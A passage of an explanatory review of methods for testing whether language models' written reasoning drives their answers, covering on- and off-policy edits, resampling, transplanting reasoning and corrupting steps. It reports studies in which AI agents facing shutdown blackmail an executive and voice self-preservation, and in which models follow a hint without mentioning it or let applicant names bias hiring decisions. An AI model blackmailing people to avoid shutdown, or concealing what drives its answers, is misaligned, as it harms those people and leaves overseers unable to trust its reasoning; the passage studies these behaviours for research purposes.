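Text edits don't require choosing a vector or a strength. They can also help test whether the meaning of written reasoning affects the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's view that these texts may be "mumblings" whose meaning is incidental to any reasoning that takes place. If so, changing their meaning shouldn't systematically change the answer.

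The result depends on where the new text comes from. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues call an edit "on-policy" if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and "off-policy" if not. They tested both kinds in a scenario where an AI agent reads a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the agent down. Some models respond by blackmailing the executive.

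The researchers inserted sentences that might prevent the blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. Some were off-policy, meaning they were handwritten or came from another model or from the same model in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model continue its own text many times and selected a continuation with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences changed the rate of blackmail very little. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the blackmail.

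Macar and colleagues explain that off-policy sentences often don't fit the text, so the model ignores or quickly overrides them. Their figures for the model's immediate reaction only partly support this. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next 128 characters in 24.5 percent of cases, compared with 11.4 percent for resampled ones. But they changed the model's plan almost as often (64.7 percent of cases, compared with 67.4 percent). Either the model often returned to its old plan later, or the resampled sentences changed the plan in more important ways.

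The second possibility would be a textual version of a fat-handed intervention. A handwritten sentence might read "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a resampled one might express doubt and also mention a colleague the model could write to instead. The suggestion, rather than the doubt, could then prevent the blackmail. Macar and colleagues matched sentences by similarity of meaning, which might not exclude such additions. A researcher could check by removing everything but the doubt from the resampled sentences.

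Unnatural edits can have large effects. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup task, editing a name worked 88.2 percent of the time, more often than patching did, even though the model wouldn't have written the new name itself. The model needed a name to look up the next fact, whereas it can easily continue after a vague expression of doubt. So a near-zero effect from an unnatural edit is weak evidence that the content doesn't matter, but a large, specific effect can still be informative.

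### Ideas that come back

Deleting a sentence also doesn't always remove the idea, because the model may write it again a few lines later. This resembles self-repair inside the network, but it happens in the text, where a researcher can see it. Macar and colleagues measured it by deleting a sentence and resampling, then deleting the closest match and resampling again each time the idea returned. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it takes before it stops returning.

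They did this for four reasoning models in the blackmail scenario. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing them barely changed the decision, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003 between the outcomes with and without them. For comparison, a change in a yes-or-no outcome from 50 to 53 percent gives a divergence of about 0.002. Sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect.

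Macar and colleagues measured the effect of deleting an idea using only runs in which the idea never returned. Selecting runs this way can exaggerate the effect, because a run in which the model never again considers threatening the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever the deleted sentence contributed. The result for plans is therefore less surprising than it looks. The same selection makes the result for self-preservation more convincing, because even runs that never returned to the subject ended in much the same way.

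This is evidence that the *sentences* about survival have little influence on the decision. A tendency towards self-preservation could still exist in the activations and affect the model without appearing in the text. Macar and colleagues acknowledge this and present the finding as suggestive rather than definitive.

### Moving reasoning to another prompt

Researchers can measure an indirect effect without steering by moving the reasoning to a different prompt, as Zaman and Srivastava did with hinted reasoning. Macar and colleagues moved it one sentence at a time, using a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint towards a wrong option made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they took one piece of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it.

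1. Cut the reasoning off after its first sentence.
2. Put this sentence after the same question without the hint.
3. Let the model continue 100 times, and record how often it chooses the wrong option.
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

The wrong option became more common as the transplanted text grew longer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The new prompt contained no hint and the model computed all activations afresh, so the hint can only have influenced the answer through the transplanted text. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the reasoning is real but biased, and not a justification for an answer the model had already chosen.

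But we can't attribute the gradual rise to the hint without a comparison. The researchers selected texts that ended in the wrong answer, and any such text should lead the model towards that answer as more of it appears, even without a hint. Runs that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would show how much of the rise comes from this selection. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, was 30 percent less common with a hint than without one, and that comparison is better evidence that the hint changes how the model reasons.

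The transplant also does not measure the hint's direct effect on the answer. To measure that, the researcher would have to take reasoning the model wrote without the hint and place it after the prompt that includes the hint. If the model still switched to the hinted answer, some of the hint's influence would bypass the written reasoning.

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job applicant. They kept the résumé the same but changed the name to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. They then used a regression to estimate how much of the name's effect passed through the sentences in the reasoning. The average over eight résumés was 77.5 percent, and the effect through the reasoning was statistically significant for five of them.

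This figure is weaker evidence than the transplants because it comes from a regression on which sentences appeared, without changing any of them. A name could make an unfavourable sentence more likely and separately affect the decision, and the regression would count the whole association as mediation. In the paper's own example, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a negative decision 99 percent of the time, but writing it has almost no effect on the decision because the earlier text has already determined the answer.

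### Corrupting one step at a time

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put an error into one step of the reasoning and measured how far the model's confidence in the right answer fell. Confidence here is the gap between the logit of the right answer and that of its strongest rival, scaled to make models comparable. Their score is

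score = (gap with the original text − gap with the corrupted text) / |gap with the original text| × 100

If the error reduces the gap from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If another answer becomes more likely than the right one, the score exceeds 100. A negative score means the model became more confident after the corruption.

Ye and colleagues tried to keep the corrupted text natural. Its length could change by at most two tokens. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text, could rise by a factor of at most 1.5 for school maths problems and 3.5 for the other two tasks. The higher limit allows much less natural text.

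On the maths problems, Llama and DeepSeek models both scored above 96. On a logic task, the Llama model scored 84.3 and the DeepSeek model 20.6, while a Gemma model scored −52.5 despite answering 99 percent of the questions correctly. The most influential step usually came 70 to 85 percent of the way through the reasoning. Ye and colleagues call this point the reasoning horizon and report that later steps contribute little or even reduce confidence.

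The high maths scores suggest that the answer depends on the text, but not necessarily on the corrupted step. When Ye and colleagues changed a step, they also cut off everything after it. An error in step 2 of 6 leaves the model with two steps instead of six, and the missing calculations alone could make it less confident. To measure the effect of the error, we'd have to compare the model's confidence with its confidence after a text that stops at the same point without an error.

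The horizon is also partly a product of its definition. It is the step with the highest average score, excluding the first, so every later step has to score lower. In the maths problems it was step 5 of 6, and a final step that mostly restates the result might well contribute little.

Gemma's confidence rose by about half (a score of −52.5) when the researchers changed and shortened the text of its reasoning, so something in the text did affect the answer, as claim 1 requires. Ye and colleagues interpret the negative score as a sign that the reasoning is a rationalisation and doesn't drive the answer, but the result only calls into question whether the correct steps helped.

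### What natural text can and can't settle

Resampling avoids most of the problems of unnatural activations. Software usually picks each token partly at random, so a model may write different sentences in two runs after the same text. In both runs the model computes all its activations itself, without being forced into an unnatural state or having a component removed, so P2 and P3 hold automatically. The activations before the sentence are also identical in the two runs, so a hidden plan can't explain why the answers differ. If one sentence leads to "yes" in 80 of 100 continuations and the other in 30, the choice of sentence caused the difference, and its influence passed through the text.

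This is the best available evidence for claim 3, but researchers can obtain it only where the model could plausibly write something different. A competent model almost never writes a hypotenuse of 17 for legs of 5 and 12, so researchers would have almost no alternatives to sample. Resampling therefore suits decisions and open questions better than calculations with one correct result. It also shows only the effect of a whole sentence, so researchers still have to vary the wording and the content separately to find out which matters.

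Text experiments also can't show how the model uses a sentence internally. If an edit changes a number in the reasoning, two models might both change their answers, one by calculating with the new number and the other by recalling an answer it associates with that number. Text experiments can't detect information that the text doesn't express, either. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on activations at the end of reasoning that never mentioned a hint. In Qwen and Gemma models, the probes identified the hinted option more than 86 percent of the time, even though some of the answers didn't follow the hint. The information was still available to the model, but researchers would have to intervene on the activations to find out whether it affected the answer.

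Reading the text alone is even less informative. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) looked for the steps a model needed by removing steps from its reasoning as long as it still answered correctly and the remaining text stayed reasonably probable. Probes on the model's activations could tell necessary steps from removable ones at least 80 percent of the time, even before the model had written the steps that followed. A strong language model that read only the text was right at most 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.
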